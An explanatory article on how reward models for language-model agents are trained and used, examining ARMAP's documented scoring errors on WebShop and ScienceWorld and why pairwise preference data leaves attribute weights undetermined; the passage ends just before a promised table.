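# Reward models that lack everyday knowledge: misjudged attributes and their effect on agents' choices

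## How learned scorers are trained and how agents use them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the quality of an answer or a whole course of action. Developers usually make one by training a language model on pairs of attempts at the same task, with the better attempt in each pair marked. They then use its scores to choose among attempts, or to train another model to produce attempts that score well. Both uses depend on accurate scores, but scores can be wrong for ordinary reasons. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *ARMAP* a reward model that gave more weight to the colour of a window shade than to its size, and one that failed to identify which of two animals lives longer.

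### Why an agent needs a scorer

In this field, an agent is a language model that acts in steps in an environment. On a shopping website, for example, it types a search, reads the results, clicks on a product and continues until it buys something or runs out of steps. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including both actions and observations. Because a language model samples its actions from a probability distribution, the same agent with the same instruction may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

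This makes it worthwhile to attempt a task several times. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled trajectories from across the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The pool contained at least one correct trajectory for 98.9% of the tasks. Always choosing a correct trajectory when one existed would therefore solve almost the whole benchmark, so the hard part is identifying the correct trajectories. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) similarly states that more sampling raises the share of tasks solved at least once much faster than selection methods can make use of the extra solutions.

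Learned scorers achieve some of this possible improvement, but the amount varies between benchmarks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 4 billion parameters to find mistakes in trajectories and used it to pick the best of an agent's runs. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench, where agents repair real software.

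Software comes with tests that a program can run, and a benchmark for shopping agents can grade a purchase against an answer key. But a customer who wants a window shade has no answer key, so a learned scorer has to judge the purchase instead.

### From comparisons to a score

The standard recipe starts from an ordinary language model and adds one small layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to attempt y at instruction x. Training needs a rule that connects these numbers to the marked pairs, and nearly everyone takes it from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. Under that model, the probability that attempt A is the preferred one is

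$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The right-hand form is the sigmoid function, σ, applied to the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the model so that the pairs in the data become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, for each pair with a chosen attempt y_c and a rejected attempt y_r,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

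Suppose a reward model scores one purchase 2.0 and another 1.0. The formula turns the difference of 1 into a 73% probability that the first purchase is better. The loss is 0.31 if the first purchase is labeled as better in the training data, and 1.31 if the second is. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. Once the model scores a pair correctly with a gap of 3, the probability is 95%, the loss is 0.05, and training on that pair barely changes the model.

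Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same result because only differences matter, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback. Both attempts in a pair answer the same instruction, so adding the same amount to every score for that instruction does not change the loss. A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean "mostly right", and nothing in the training makes a 2.0 on one instruction comparable with a 1.5 on another.

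The rankings used for training don't have to come from people. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists known correct answers and the verdicts of other language models as alternative sources. The mathematics is the same when a correct answer is paired with an incorrect one, and Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book*, still counts the result as a Bradley-Terry model. For agents, the pair usually consists of a trajectory that carried out the instruction and one that did not.

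A reward model can also be trained to predict the value of a state directly. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) has an agent explore a branching tree of possible actions, then estimates each state's value from the final rewards of the attempts that pass through it. The reward model learns to predict these estimates by minimizing squared error. This gives a score for every intermediate step, but it works only where the environment provides a final reward.

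### Prompting a judge instead

A general language model can also act as a scorer, called an LLM judge, without further training. It receives the instruction, one or more attempts and some grading criteria, and returns a score or a preference. An LLM judge takes little work to set up and retains whatever the model learned in its general training.

A judge model that must answer with a whole number often gives competent attempts the same score. Kwok and colleagues measured ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. They instead average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. A judge that puts 60% on 15 and 40% on 16 then returns 15.4 instead of 15. As the number of score levels in the average rose from one to twenty, the share of pairs in which the correct trajectory got the higher score rose from 73.1% to 77.5%.

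Small prompted models do badly at picking trajectories. Xia and colleagues tested an agent built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent scored 57.8 with a single attempt in which it always took the most likely action. Choosing the best of five attempts with their trained reward model raised the score to 62.4, while choosing with a prompted model of the same size gave 55.6, worse than the single attempt. Both models are much smaller than today's judges, so the comparison mostly shows what training adds when size is equal. Trained reward models often fail outside the domains covered in their training, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to the training data.

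Reward models and judges overlap. *RightDiff* (2026) describes generative reward models, which write out a judgment before giving a preference, as a judge does, but are trained for the task. Papers on agents also use "verifier" for any of these. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) defines a score-based verifier as a function from a recorded run to one number.

### What an agent does with the number

The simplest way to use a scorer is best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete attempts, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring. The scorer only needs to rank attempts at the same instruction, but each attempt needs its own copy of the environment. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* that an agent working on somebody's own computer has only one copy. At each turn, they instead have one model propose several next actions and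 another pick the one to run. This raised accuracy on terminal tasks by 5–10%, but it required a lot of computation, and the model picking the actions was stronger at the tasks than the model proposing them.

Agents can also make attempts one after another. In Reflexion, an agent that fails writes a short note on what went wrong and tries again with the note in its context, without any change to its weights. Chen and colleagues ended this loop when their reward model scored a trajectory above a threshold, or after ten trials. They had to set the threshold separately for different tasks and agents, as expected, because the scores have no fixed zero. When no trial scored above the threshold, they submitted the last one on WebShop and the first one in their science environment, regardless of score. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* uses a more natural rule, in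 which the agent retries once after a failure and keeps the attempt that scored higher.

Tree search uses the scorer before an attempt is finished. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), the agent proposes several actions from its current page, a prompted model rates the states as the search reaches them, and the search continues from the most promising one within a fixed budget. Monte Carlo tree search, the variant Chen and colleagues used, also counts visits so that it sometimes returns to branches it has explored less. Beam search is simpler. Xia and colleagues used it to keep the five best of 25 candidate states at each step, which raised the WebShop score from 62.4 with best-of-five to 64.4. All these methods need to score unfinished attempts, and a wrong score can cut off a good branch too early. They also need to return to earlier states, which Bhandari and colleagues consider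 impractical in many real settings, such as after a completed purchase.

Unlike the methods so far, reinforcement learning changes the agent itself. The model in training produces attempts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the trained model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, over thousands of rounds or more. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Lambert describes a related but cruder method, rejection sampling, which generates many answers, keeps the best-scoring ones and trains the model on them as examples of good answers.

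Learned scores matter most in reinforcement learning when no program can check the result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how developers use scores based on written criteria to extend reinforcement learning to tasks such as creative writing. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same verifier for computer-use agents both as a training reward and as a best-of-N selector.

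### ARMAP: a reward model without human labels

Chen and colleagues, at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to improve shopping and laboratory agents without retraining them. Their premise is that for most agent tasks, evaluating is easier than generating. Finding a particular canvas sneaker takes a series of correct searches and clicks, while checking whether the product on the final page is that sneaker should take one look. If so, a small reward model could steer a much larger agent. Labeled trajectories for training such a model are not readily available online, so their method, ARMAP, generates them.

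Llama 3 70B, an open language model, first proposes an instruction based on a state of the environment, and an agent tries to carry it out. The agent often fails, so the language model reads the finished trajectory and rewrites the instruction to describe what the agent did. The trajectory then counts as a success at the new instruction, and no human has to judge the attempt.

Each successful trajectory is paired with a failed one. The language model creates the failure by altering actions in the successful trajectory, under a prompt requiring that the result "should not meet all requirements of the task description." This wording allows both near misses and nonsense, and the published samples include both. One WebShop instruction asks for two Bluetooth speaker units for a soundbar, at 4 ohms and 6 watts, for under $50. The agent buys a 6-watt pair for $28.36 in the good trajectory, but in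 the bad one it buys a 20-watt set for $42.66 after writing, wrongly in the case of power, that the product matches the required impedance, power and price. Each thing an instruction asks for is a condition, and a trajectory that meets only some of the conditions, like this one, is a partial match. In a much cruder sample from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of elementary science experiments, the failing agent is told to move a jug to a box in the kitchen but tries to connect a painting to the kitchen and itself to a bathtub.

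In this way Chen and colleagues produced 2,436 pairs for WebShop, 4,064 for ScienceWorld and 37,885 for the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. They trained a separate version of VILA on the pairs for each environment. VILA is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, which takes screenshots as well as text. They replaced its text output with a single score and used the Bradley-Terry loss given above. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent, best-of-N on ScienceWorld scored 57.3 using the model trained on pairs, but 47.2 when they trained the same kind of model to label each trajectory separately as good or bad.

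The measure of success on WebShop was the matching reward, the benchmark's own formula for grading a purchase against the instruction. The Llama agent averaged 52.0 when it sampled a single attempt. With the reward model it reached 56.5 under Reflexion, 62.0 under best-of-N and 66.8 under tree search. Weaker agents gained more. Mistral 7B, for example, rose from 17.7 to 54.4 with best-of-N. On ScienceWorld, the trained 3-billion-parameter reward model also did better than a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama at choosing among an agent's attempts. A Phi agent of 3.8 billion parameters scored 9.6 unaided, 16.0 when the Llama model chose and 20.0 when the reward model did. Under tree search the gap was smaller, with 28.3 for the reward model and 26.5 for the Llama model.

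Best-of-N helped the strongest agent, the large Llama, less on ScienceWorld. On task variants seen in training, it scored 57.3, compared with 57.2 for taking the likeliest action at each step. When the reward model was trained on a fifth of the pairs, the score fell to 52.1, below the 53.9 of a single sampled attempt, so using the reward model was worse than picking an attempt at random. Chen and colleagues interpret their data-reduction results as a sign that the method works well with little data, but the result for this agent doesn't support that.

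## The recorded failures: a window shade and two animals

Average scores don't show which attempts a reward model ranked wrongly. In an appendix to *ARMAP*, Chen and colleagues present three pairs of attempts in which their reward model scored the worse one higher. The pairs concern toothpaste, a window shade and the lifespans of animals. Chen and colleagues give no other examples and don't count how often each error occurred.

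### An overlooked condition

They say the most common error is that the reward model misses one of several conditions in an instruction. In their example, a customer wants fluoride-free toothpaste for fresh breath, in a 3.5-ounce size and a pack of four, for under $50. Both attempts searched for "fluoride free", selected the pack of four and stayed under the price limit. One bought a fluoride-free toothpaste and earned the full benchmark reward of 1.0. The other bought one from the same brand that contains fluoride and earned 0.75. The reward model scored the second purchase higher.

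In Chen and colleagues' figure, the words "with Fluoride" are in the product's title, although they write that this detail was hidden in the product description. Finding the words did not require reading a long page, and the choice required no outside knowledge. A scorer that looked for the word "fluoride" and ignored the word "free" would make this mistake, but a single example cannot establish that this was the cause.

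### The right colour in the wrong size

In the second example, the customer wants white blackout shades that are 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, easy to install and under $90. In one attempt, the agent chose a $78.49 product and selected the right size but no colour. In the other, it chose a different product for $89.99 and selected white but no size. The reward model rated the second attempt higher. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure of common sense, because "in everyday life, size is generally more important."

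On this reading, the shade differs from the toothpaste because the reward model could have detected both omissions and still scored the worse attempt higher. Misweighting means that a reward model scores the right conditions, but meeting one raises the score too much or too little compared with meeting another. A reward model can easily learn this error because its training pairs show which attempt is better but not which condition matters more.

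For a window shade, it is reasonable to rank size first. A shade that is too wide won't fit inside the window frame and one that is too narrow lets in light at the sides, while a black shade of the right size still darkens the room. But Chen and colleagues made this judgement themselves, without asking any customers, and the ranking may not hold for other products. Someone buying a scarf to match a coat would probably accept one a few inches longer or shorter.

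The main part of the paper even presents a choice of colour over size as a success. The customer wanted a blue women's coat for under $80. Without the reward model, the agent selected the size "large" and no colour. With the reward model, it selected blue and no size, which was correct because the instruction named a colour but no size. However, a reward model that favoured any purchase with a selected colour would get the coat right and the window shade wrong, so this success is not evidence that the model had learned when colour matters.

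### How WebShop grades a partial match

The shade and the toothpaste both come from WebShop, so the benchmark's own grades offer a second opinion on which purchase was better. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, had crowd workers write each instruction for a particular target product. A program then grades a purchase by the matching reward:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{m_{\text{att}} + m_{\text{opt}} + m_{\text{price}}}{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + 1}$$

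Here n is the number of attributes or options in the instruction, and m is the number of those that the purchase has. Attributes (att) are properties of the product, such as "easy to install", and options (opt) are choices on the product page, such as a size or a colour. The last term in the numerator is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it is not. The fraction is therefore the share of the instruction's conditions that the purchase meets.

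The factor in front, r_type, can be 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. It lowers the grade when the product is obviously a different type from the target. For example, butter and plant-based meat might both be cruelty-free and come in packs of two, but neither can replace the other.

Suppose the shade instruction contains one attribute (easy to install), two options (the size and the colour) and a price limit, and that both products are of the right type. A purchase that misses only the colour meets three of the four conditions:

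$$r = 1 \cdot \frac{1 + 1 + 1}{1 + 2 + 1} = \frac{3}{4}$$

A purchase that misses only the size also earns 3/4. Because all conditions have equal weight, even a scorer that predicted the matching reward perfectly would not rate the shade that fits any higher. The formula therefore cannot detect the error that Chen and colleagues describe.

Yet the reported grades are 0.8 for the shade with the right size and 0.4 for the white one. A grade of 0.8 is impossible with four conditions, so the instruction probably had five, with two attributes instead of one. Missing either the colour or the size then lowers the grade by 0.2, so the whole difference of 0.4 between the purchases must come from something else. Either the white shade failed two further conditions, or it matched the product type poorly and the factor in front halved its grade.

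Chen and colleagues do not break the grades down, so readers cannot tell which it was. The reward model did choose the worse purchase by the benchmark's standard, but that purchase's lower grade was not due to size mattering more than colour. The model may have overlooked whatever else was wrong with the white shade, which would make this another case like the toothpaste. The example is therefore weaker evidence of misweighting than it first appears.

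The same shade instruction appears in Yao and colleagues' paper, where a human shopper earned the full reward in eight actions. The store therefore stocked a shade that met every condition, but the reward model was choosing between two imperfect attempts. On the real Amazon website, Yao and colleagues gave the same instruction to an agent trained to imitate human shoppers. It chose a pack of white shades measuring 36 by 72 inches. No reward model ranked that agent's attempts, so an agent can get the colour right and the size wrong even without a misweighted reward model.

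### What the human graders checked

Yao and colleagues compared the matching reward with human grading on 200 purchases, half made by average crowd workers and half by the best ones. For the average workers, the matching reward's mean grade was 74.9 out of 100 and the human graders' was 76.3, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of grades. For the best workers, the means were 81.5 and 89.9, and the correlation was 0.77.

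The program was stricter mainly because it missed synonyms. If the customer wanted something "lightweight" and the product page had "easy carry", a person gave credit but the program did not. In *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, Yang, Chen and Narasimhan later revised the formula to recognise synonyms, which raised the program's grade from 81.5 to 87.7 and closed about three quarters of the gap.

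These comparisons do not test the weights, however. The human graders decided for themselves whether a purchase met each condition, but combined their decisions with the same formula, which weights every condition equally. They did not say which of two imperfect purchases they would rather receive. The agreement is evidence that the matching reward correctly counts the conditions met, but it does not show how well the reward reflects what a customer would prefer. Yao and colleagues note that the formula could give more weight to attributes, options or price.

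The other measure, the success rate, doesn't help either. It is the share of purchases that earn the full reward, so every partial match counts as a failure.

### The dragonfly and the chipmunk

The third example comes from ScienceWorld. The instruction is to find the animals outside and focus on the one with the longest lifespan, then on the one with the shortest. The agent answers with the "focus on" command. It found a parrot egg, a baby chipmunk and a baby dragonfly, and in both attempts it correctly chose the parrot first. It then chose the dragonfly in one attempt, earning 1.0, and the chipmunk in the other, earning 0.83. The reward model preferred the attempt with the chipmunk.

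Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward model lacks the necessary biological knowledge. If they are right, this is a factual gap, a case where a scorer lacks, or does not use, a fact it needs to judge whether a condition is met. A single pair is weak evidence for this, since a reward model that scored at random would also choose the chipmunk half the time.

In one of the attempts, before choosing the dragonfly, the agent wrote that dragonflies live for a few weeks to a few months. The reward model may not have received this sentence, because Chen and colleagues define a trajectory as actions and observations only, and their published training sample for ScienceWorld contains none of the agent's reasoning. If it did receive the sentence, it had the fact and failed to use it, so missing knowledge would not explain the error.

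*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes three lifespan tasks, in which an agent must identify the longest-lived animal, the shortest-lived animal or both. The program picks three animals from a list of long-lived, medium-lived and short-lived ones, so the agent only needs to know roughly how their lifespans compare, for example that a turtle outlives a bee.

Adult dragonflies usually live for weeks or months, as the agent wrote, but they first spend a few months to several years underwater as larvae, depending on the species. Wild chipmunks often live for two or three years, so a slow-growing dragonfly can outlive a chipmunk if the larval years count, and biologically they do. The "baby" dragonfly in this task would be a larva in nature.

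Most people would still answer "dragonfly", which is also the benchmark's answer. Wang and colleagues designed the benchmark at the level of elementary-school science, but a scorer with detailed knowledge of insects could defensibly depart from its answer key. A clearer test of missing knowledge would use animals whose order does not depend on how one counts.

The wrong answer still earned 0.83 because ScienceWorld gives partial credit. Each task has a few required goals and between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, and meeting any of them raises the score, so the score is only loosely related to whether the agent knew the biology. In another attempt in *Agentic-OPD* (2026), the agent correctly decides that a crocodile outlives a beaver but never gives the final "focus on" command, and it also earns partial credit.

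An agent can also fail before it needs any knowledge of biology. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (2026) describes a small 1.7-billion-parameter model attempting the same longest-then-shortest task. The model started in the greenhouse, could not work out how to open the door to the outside, and still had a score of zero after ten turns. A stronger model then took over and earned the full score within five more turns.

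The original results from 2022 support the same conclusion. On the longest-then-shortest task, Wang and colleagues' network of 1.5 million parameters, trained by trial and error in the simulation, scored 0.31 on average. Two models of 11 billion parameters, previously trained to answer science questions, scored 0.02 and 0.20. The larger models very likely knew more about animals, so the smaller network's higher score must have come from other skills.

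### How the failures compare with the gains

Despite such errors, the reward model improved the average result for every agent that Chen and colleagues tested in their three main environments. The table compares agents that always take the most likely action, without a reward model, to agents that use tree search guided by the reward model. All scores are out of 100, and the ScienceWorld scores are for task variants that the reward model had not seen in training.

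| Agent | WebShop | ScienceWorld | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.4 → 66.8 | 55.1 → 55.9 | 6.0 → 24.0 |
| Llama 8B | 57.7 → 60.2 | 23.8 → 24.9 | 2.0 → 9.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.2 → 58.2 | 19.6 → 23.4 | 1.0 → 4.0 |
| Phi 3.8B | 42.4 → 53.7 | 6.5 → 24.3 | 2.1 → 10.0 |

Chen and colleagues tested best-of-N instead of tree search in two other environments. The success rate rose from 18% to 30% on one set of household tasks and from 30% to 45% on another, and the score on simulated medical cases rose from 14.0 to 44.3.

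These averages don't measure how common the three errors are. WebShop's matching reward gives colour and size the same weight, so a reward model that always put colour before size would not lower the average score if the purchases were otherwise equally good.

The error lowers the average ScienceWorld score only slightly. A copy of the benchmark's task list on Ecosyste.ms gives 125 variations of the longest-then-shortest task, out of about 7,200 variations in total. If a reward model picked the wrong second animal in all 125 and lost 0.17 each time, as in the recorded case, the average over all variations would fall by only 0.3 points out of 100. A developer who looked only at the average could miss that the model lacks any knowledge of short-lived animals.

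With tree search, the largest agent's WebShop score was still 33.2 points short of perfect. This gap also does not show how much the reward model's errors lowered the score. Some of it comes from the reward model rejecting good purchases, and some from the agent never finding one. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the agent's attempts included a full match, so the two causes cannot be separated from their results.

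Chen and colleagues also tried a larger reward model (13 billion parameters instead of 3 billion), which one might expect to have learned more facts. With best-of-N on the ScienceWorld variants seen in training, it raised the largest agent's score from 57.3 to 61.2, but the Llama 8B agent's score fell from 35.7 to 34.3 and the Phi agent's from 20.0 to 19.5. They do not say whether the larger model ranked the dragonfly correctly. They suggest training on more complex and detailed conditions and adding a prompted language model's general knowledge to the score, but they tested neither fix on the three failures.

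## Why training pairs do not show which attribute matters more

A reward model can give colour more weight than size even if it has learned a great deal about window shades. The pairs used to train ARMAP's reward model contain no comparison between the two attributes, so their relative weight depends on chance details of the data and training.

### What the pairs leave open

Chen and colleagues paired every success with a failure. If the agent bought a black shade in the right size in the failed attempt, training on the pair raises the weight of colour, which is the amount the right colour adds to the score. If it bought a white shade in the wrong size, training raises the weight of size. After enough pairs, the reward model has learned that both colour and size count. But no pair contains both the black shade that fits and the white shade that doesn't, and the reward model has to rank these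 two when the agent never finds a full match.

Any scorer that gives both conditions a positive weight ranks all these pairs correctly. One scorer might add 5 points for the right colour and 3 for the right size, and another might do the reverse. The two would rank an item with only the right colour and an item with only the right size in opposite orders, yet a developer would measure 100% accuracy for both scorers on new pairs built the same way.

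A choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices do not show which preference is stronger. The paper notes that, for a fixed set of items, comparisons determine the Bradley-Terry scores only if the comparisons are strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. In pairs like ARMAP's, the failed attempt never wins, so no chain leads from a partial match to anything else.

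Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, derive a similar requirement from the statistics of cause and effect. For a reward model to generalise reliably, every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing in the compared answers. ARMAP's design never pairs one partial match with another.

A model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can learn something about preference strength from better pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated items with 20 random attributes each and paired them at random, so a typical pair involved many trade-offs. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on just 50 error-free comparisons learned score differences whose sizes had a correlation of 0.53 with the true sizes. This suggests that the main problem in the shade case is the choice of pairs, and that pairs comparing two partial matches would supply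 some of the missing information.

### A worked example with two conditions

A small calculation shows what determines the weights when the pairs do not. It is an illustration, not a result from ARMAP. Suppose the score is

$$r = w_c C + w_s S$$

where C is 1 if the colour is right and 0 if it is wrong, and S does the same for size. A full match scores w_c + w_s. It beats a purchase in the wrong colour by w_c and a purchase in the wrong size by w_s. If a share p of the failed purchases have the wrong colour and the rest have the wrong size, the average comparison loss is

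$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(w_c) - (1-p) \log \sigma(w_s)$$

Training by gradient descent starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Write t for the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The weights then grow at the rates

$$\frac{dw_c}{dt} = \frac{p}{1+e^{w_c}}, \qquad \frac{dw_s}{dt} = \frac{1-p}{1+e^{w_s}}$$

and solving these equations gives

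$$w_c + e^{w_c} = 1 + pt, \qquad w_s + e^{w_s} = 1 + (1-p)t$$

After long training the exponential terms dominate, so w_c is close to ln(pt) and w_s is close to ln((1−p)t). Both weights keep growing because the full match wins every time, and a larger gap always lowers the loss a little further. But t cancels out of the difference between them:

$$w_c - w_s \to \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table shows the weights when 70% of the failed purchases have the wrong colour. The last column applies the Bradley-Terry formula to two partial matches, one with the right colour but the wrong size and the other with the right size but the wrong colour.

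| Training so far (t) | Colour weight | Size weight | Difference | Probability of preferring the right colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.07 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 4.20 | 3.32 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 8.85 | 8.00 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The probability settles at 0.70, the share of colour errors in the training data. The calculation doesn't include how much a shade that doesn't fit harms the buyer. If 70% of the failures had the wrong size instead, the same procedure would rank size above colour. Under best-of-N, even a small difference in weight decides every choice between a purchase with the wrong colour and one with the wrong size.

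Stopping training early or penalising large weights changes the size of the difference but not which condition counts more. Adding examples that fail both conditions doesn't help either, because the scorer soon ranks them correctly by a wide margin, after which they hardly affect the weights.

In ARMAP, the share p depended on how Llama 3 70B altered the successful trajectories. Chen and colleagues do not report how often it changed a colour and how often it changed a size. When they used smaller language models to generate the ScienceWorld pairs, the Llama 8B agent's best-of-N score fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, but an average score is not enough to tell whether the weights changed.

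### What the example leaves out

A real reward model's network already represents many features of text and images from earlier training, and some of these are easier to build on than others. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on different base models had different strengths, even when the base models came from the same family. VILA, the base model for ARMAP's scorer, may have initially represented colour better than measurements. In the example above, an initial advantage like this would fade with enough training, but Chen and colleagues made only three passes over their WebShop pairs.

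Colour is also easier to see. It shows in a screenshot of the product, while the size often appears only in the text. Suppose the network's internal signal for colour is k times as strong as its signal for size. The difference between the two conditions' effects on the score then tends to

$$\ln\frac{k^2 p}{1-p}$$

The factor is squared because a stronger signal makes the weight grow faster and makes each unit of weight move the score further. With k = 2, the scorer prefers the right colour with probability 0.63 even if only 30% of the failures had the wrong colour. Visual salience could therefore outweigh the frequency of errors. Chen and colleagues trained a WebShop reward model without screenshots, which lowered the best-of-N score by 0.4 points for the large Llama agent and by 3.1 for Mistral. They did not check whether this model still favoured colour over size.

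Conditions can also be correlated. If purchases in the wrong colour were usually also over the price limit, a reward model could rank the pairs correctly by learning only one of these conditions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that no method can separate the effects of two features that always occur together, and that strong correlations greatly increase the amount of data needed to separate them.

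Such a correlation can come from something irrelevant to quality. *RM-R1* (2025) describes a flaw in about 30% of Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a collection of preference pairs for training reward models. In that portion, a stray formatting marker appears in every rejected answer and in none of the accepted ones. The affected pairs are mostly about mathematics and code, but a reward model could rank them all correctly by detecting the marker, without learning anything about either subject.

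All these causes are plausible for the window shade, but Chen and colleagues tested none of them.

### Why human labels only partly help

Pairs labelled by people have an advantage over ARMAP's because two real answers often differ in several ways, so the rater has to weigh one quality against another. But the label records only which answer the rater preferred, not which difference led to the choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) calls this a fundamental flaw in preference data. A general collection of preferences is also unlikely to contain many pairs with the trade-off a developer cares about, such as the size of a shade against its colour.

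Disagreement among raters does provide some information about weights. Suppose that raters choose the full match 95% of the time when the other shade has the wrong colour, but only 75% of the time when it has the wrong size, because a wrong measurement is easy to overlook. With enough labels, the two-condition model fits these percentages exactly:

$$w_c = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94, \qquad w_s = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = 1.10$$

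The weights now depend on how easily raters notice each error, and no longer on each error's share of the data. The scorer picks the shade in the right colour over the one that fits with probability 0.86, even if every rater would prefer the one that fits.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, develops this idea into a general model. The log-odds that a rater picks one answer over another are

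$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

where Δ is how much better the answer would seem after careful thought, β is how much attention the rater gives to the difference, and η is any habit or bias that favours one side. Comparisons alone can't separate these quantities. A large difference that raters rarely notice produces the same labels as a small difference that they always notice, and standard training treats both as small.

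More labels of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of the mixture. The number of labels needed to tell which answer is better also grows with 1/β², where β is the raters' attention, so halving their attention quadruples that number. Xing constructs a case with three items in which the majority is right about every pair, but the fitted scores rank the second-best item first.

Xing's evidence from real votes is less direct. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the votes contain more cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than chance would produce, and no single score can represent a cycle. Either uneven attention or differences in voters' tastes would explain these extra cycles.

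Raters can miss important flaws, such as factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, including product descriptions and news summaries, for ten types of error. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusals to answer lowered it most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

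That result may mean that the people rating quality cared little about accuracy, or that they did not notice the errors. The regression also relied on other crowdworkers to mark the errors, and they agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Unreliable marking would by itself shrink the estimated effect.

A second experiment favours the explanation that people miss errors. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write in a more or less assertive tone, then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts. The models date from 2023, but raters still have limited time and attention.

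In a newer test, described in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair, so the correct answer was known in advance. Human annotators declared a tie 18% of the time. When they chose, they picked the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time, close to the 75% in the example above. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would score that answer only about 1.2 points higher on average, however serious the errors were.

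Raters can also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever features stand out. Removing the least consistent annotators from the study's data flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. People disagree more about harm than about purchases, though, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better.

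Asking people directly how much each attribute matters may not avoid these problems. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them with how they rated 29,347 chatbot responses. On average, participants scored the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100. Yet the length of a response, its formatting and the presence of refusal language predicted its rating at least as well as text measures meant to capture factuality and the other attributes in the survey.

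Those text measures are rough, and a better measure of factuality might have predicted the ratings more strongly. People who gave an attribute high priority tended to prefer responses from models that other participants considered strong on it, but their stated priorities did not match how much weight their choices gave to features that a program could measure in the text.

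## How to tell what kind of gap a scorer has

A scorer can rank two attempts wrongly for at least four reasons, and they call for different repairs. Any of them could explain why ARMAP's reward model preferred the attempt that ended with the chipmunk to the one that ended with the dragonfly:

- The scorer overlooked a condition. It may have given credit for focusing on any two animals, whatever the instruction asked about their lifespans.
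- The fact is not in the model. Nothing in its training taught it how long these animals live.
- The fact is in the model, but the score does not use it. The same network could have answered a question about lifespans correctly.
- No general fact settles the matter, because the answer depends on what the user wants or means. A dragonfly can outlive a chipmunk if its years as a larva count, and some buyers of a window shade may care more about colour than size.

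Labelling a scorer's mistakes gives at best a rough idea of their cause. *CUARewardBench* (2025) sorts the errors that reward models made when judging recordings of computer-using agents, attributing 8 (15.1%) to missing knowledge and 19 (35.8%) to faulty reasoning by models that had the relevant knowledge. *ANCHOR* (2026) similarly classifies 20,726 failures by coding agents, using labels such as "not perceived" and "deprioritized". It warns that these labels are inferred from the constraint and a judge's written reasoning, not established by experiment. A reward model that outputs only a number leaves no written reasoning to interpret, so a tester has to change its input and see how the score responds.

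The table shows what a tester might find in the dragonfly case under each cause. The outcomes are hypothetical because Chen and colleagues did not run these tests. The causes can occur together.

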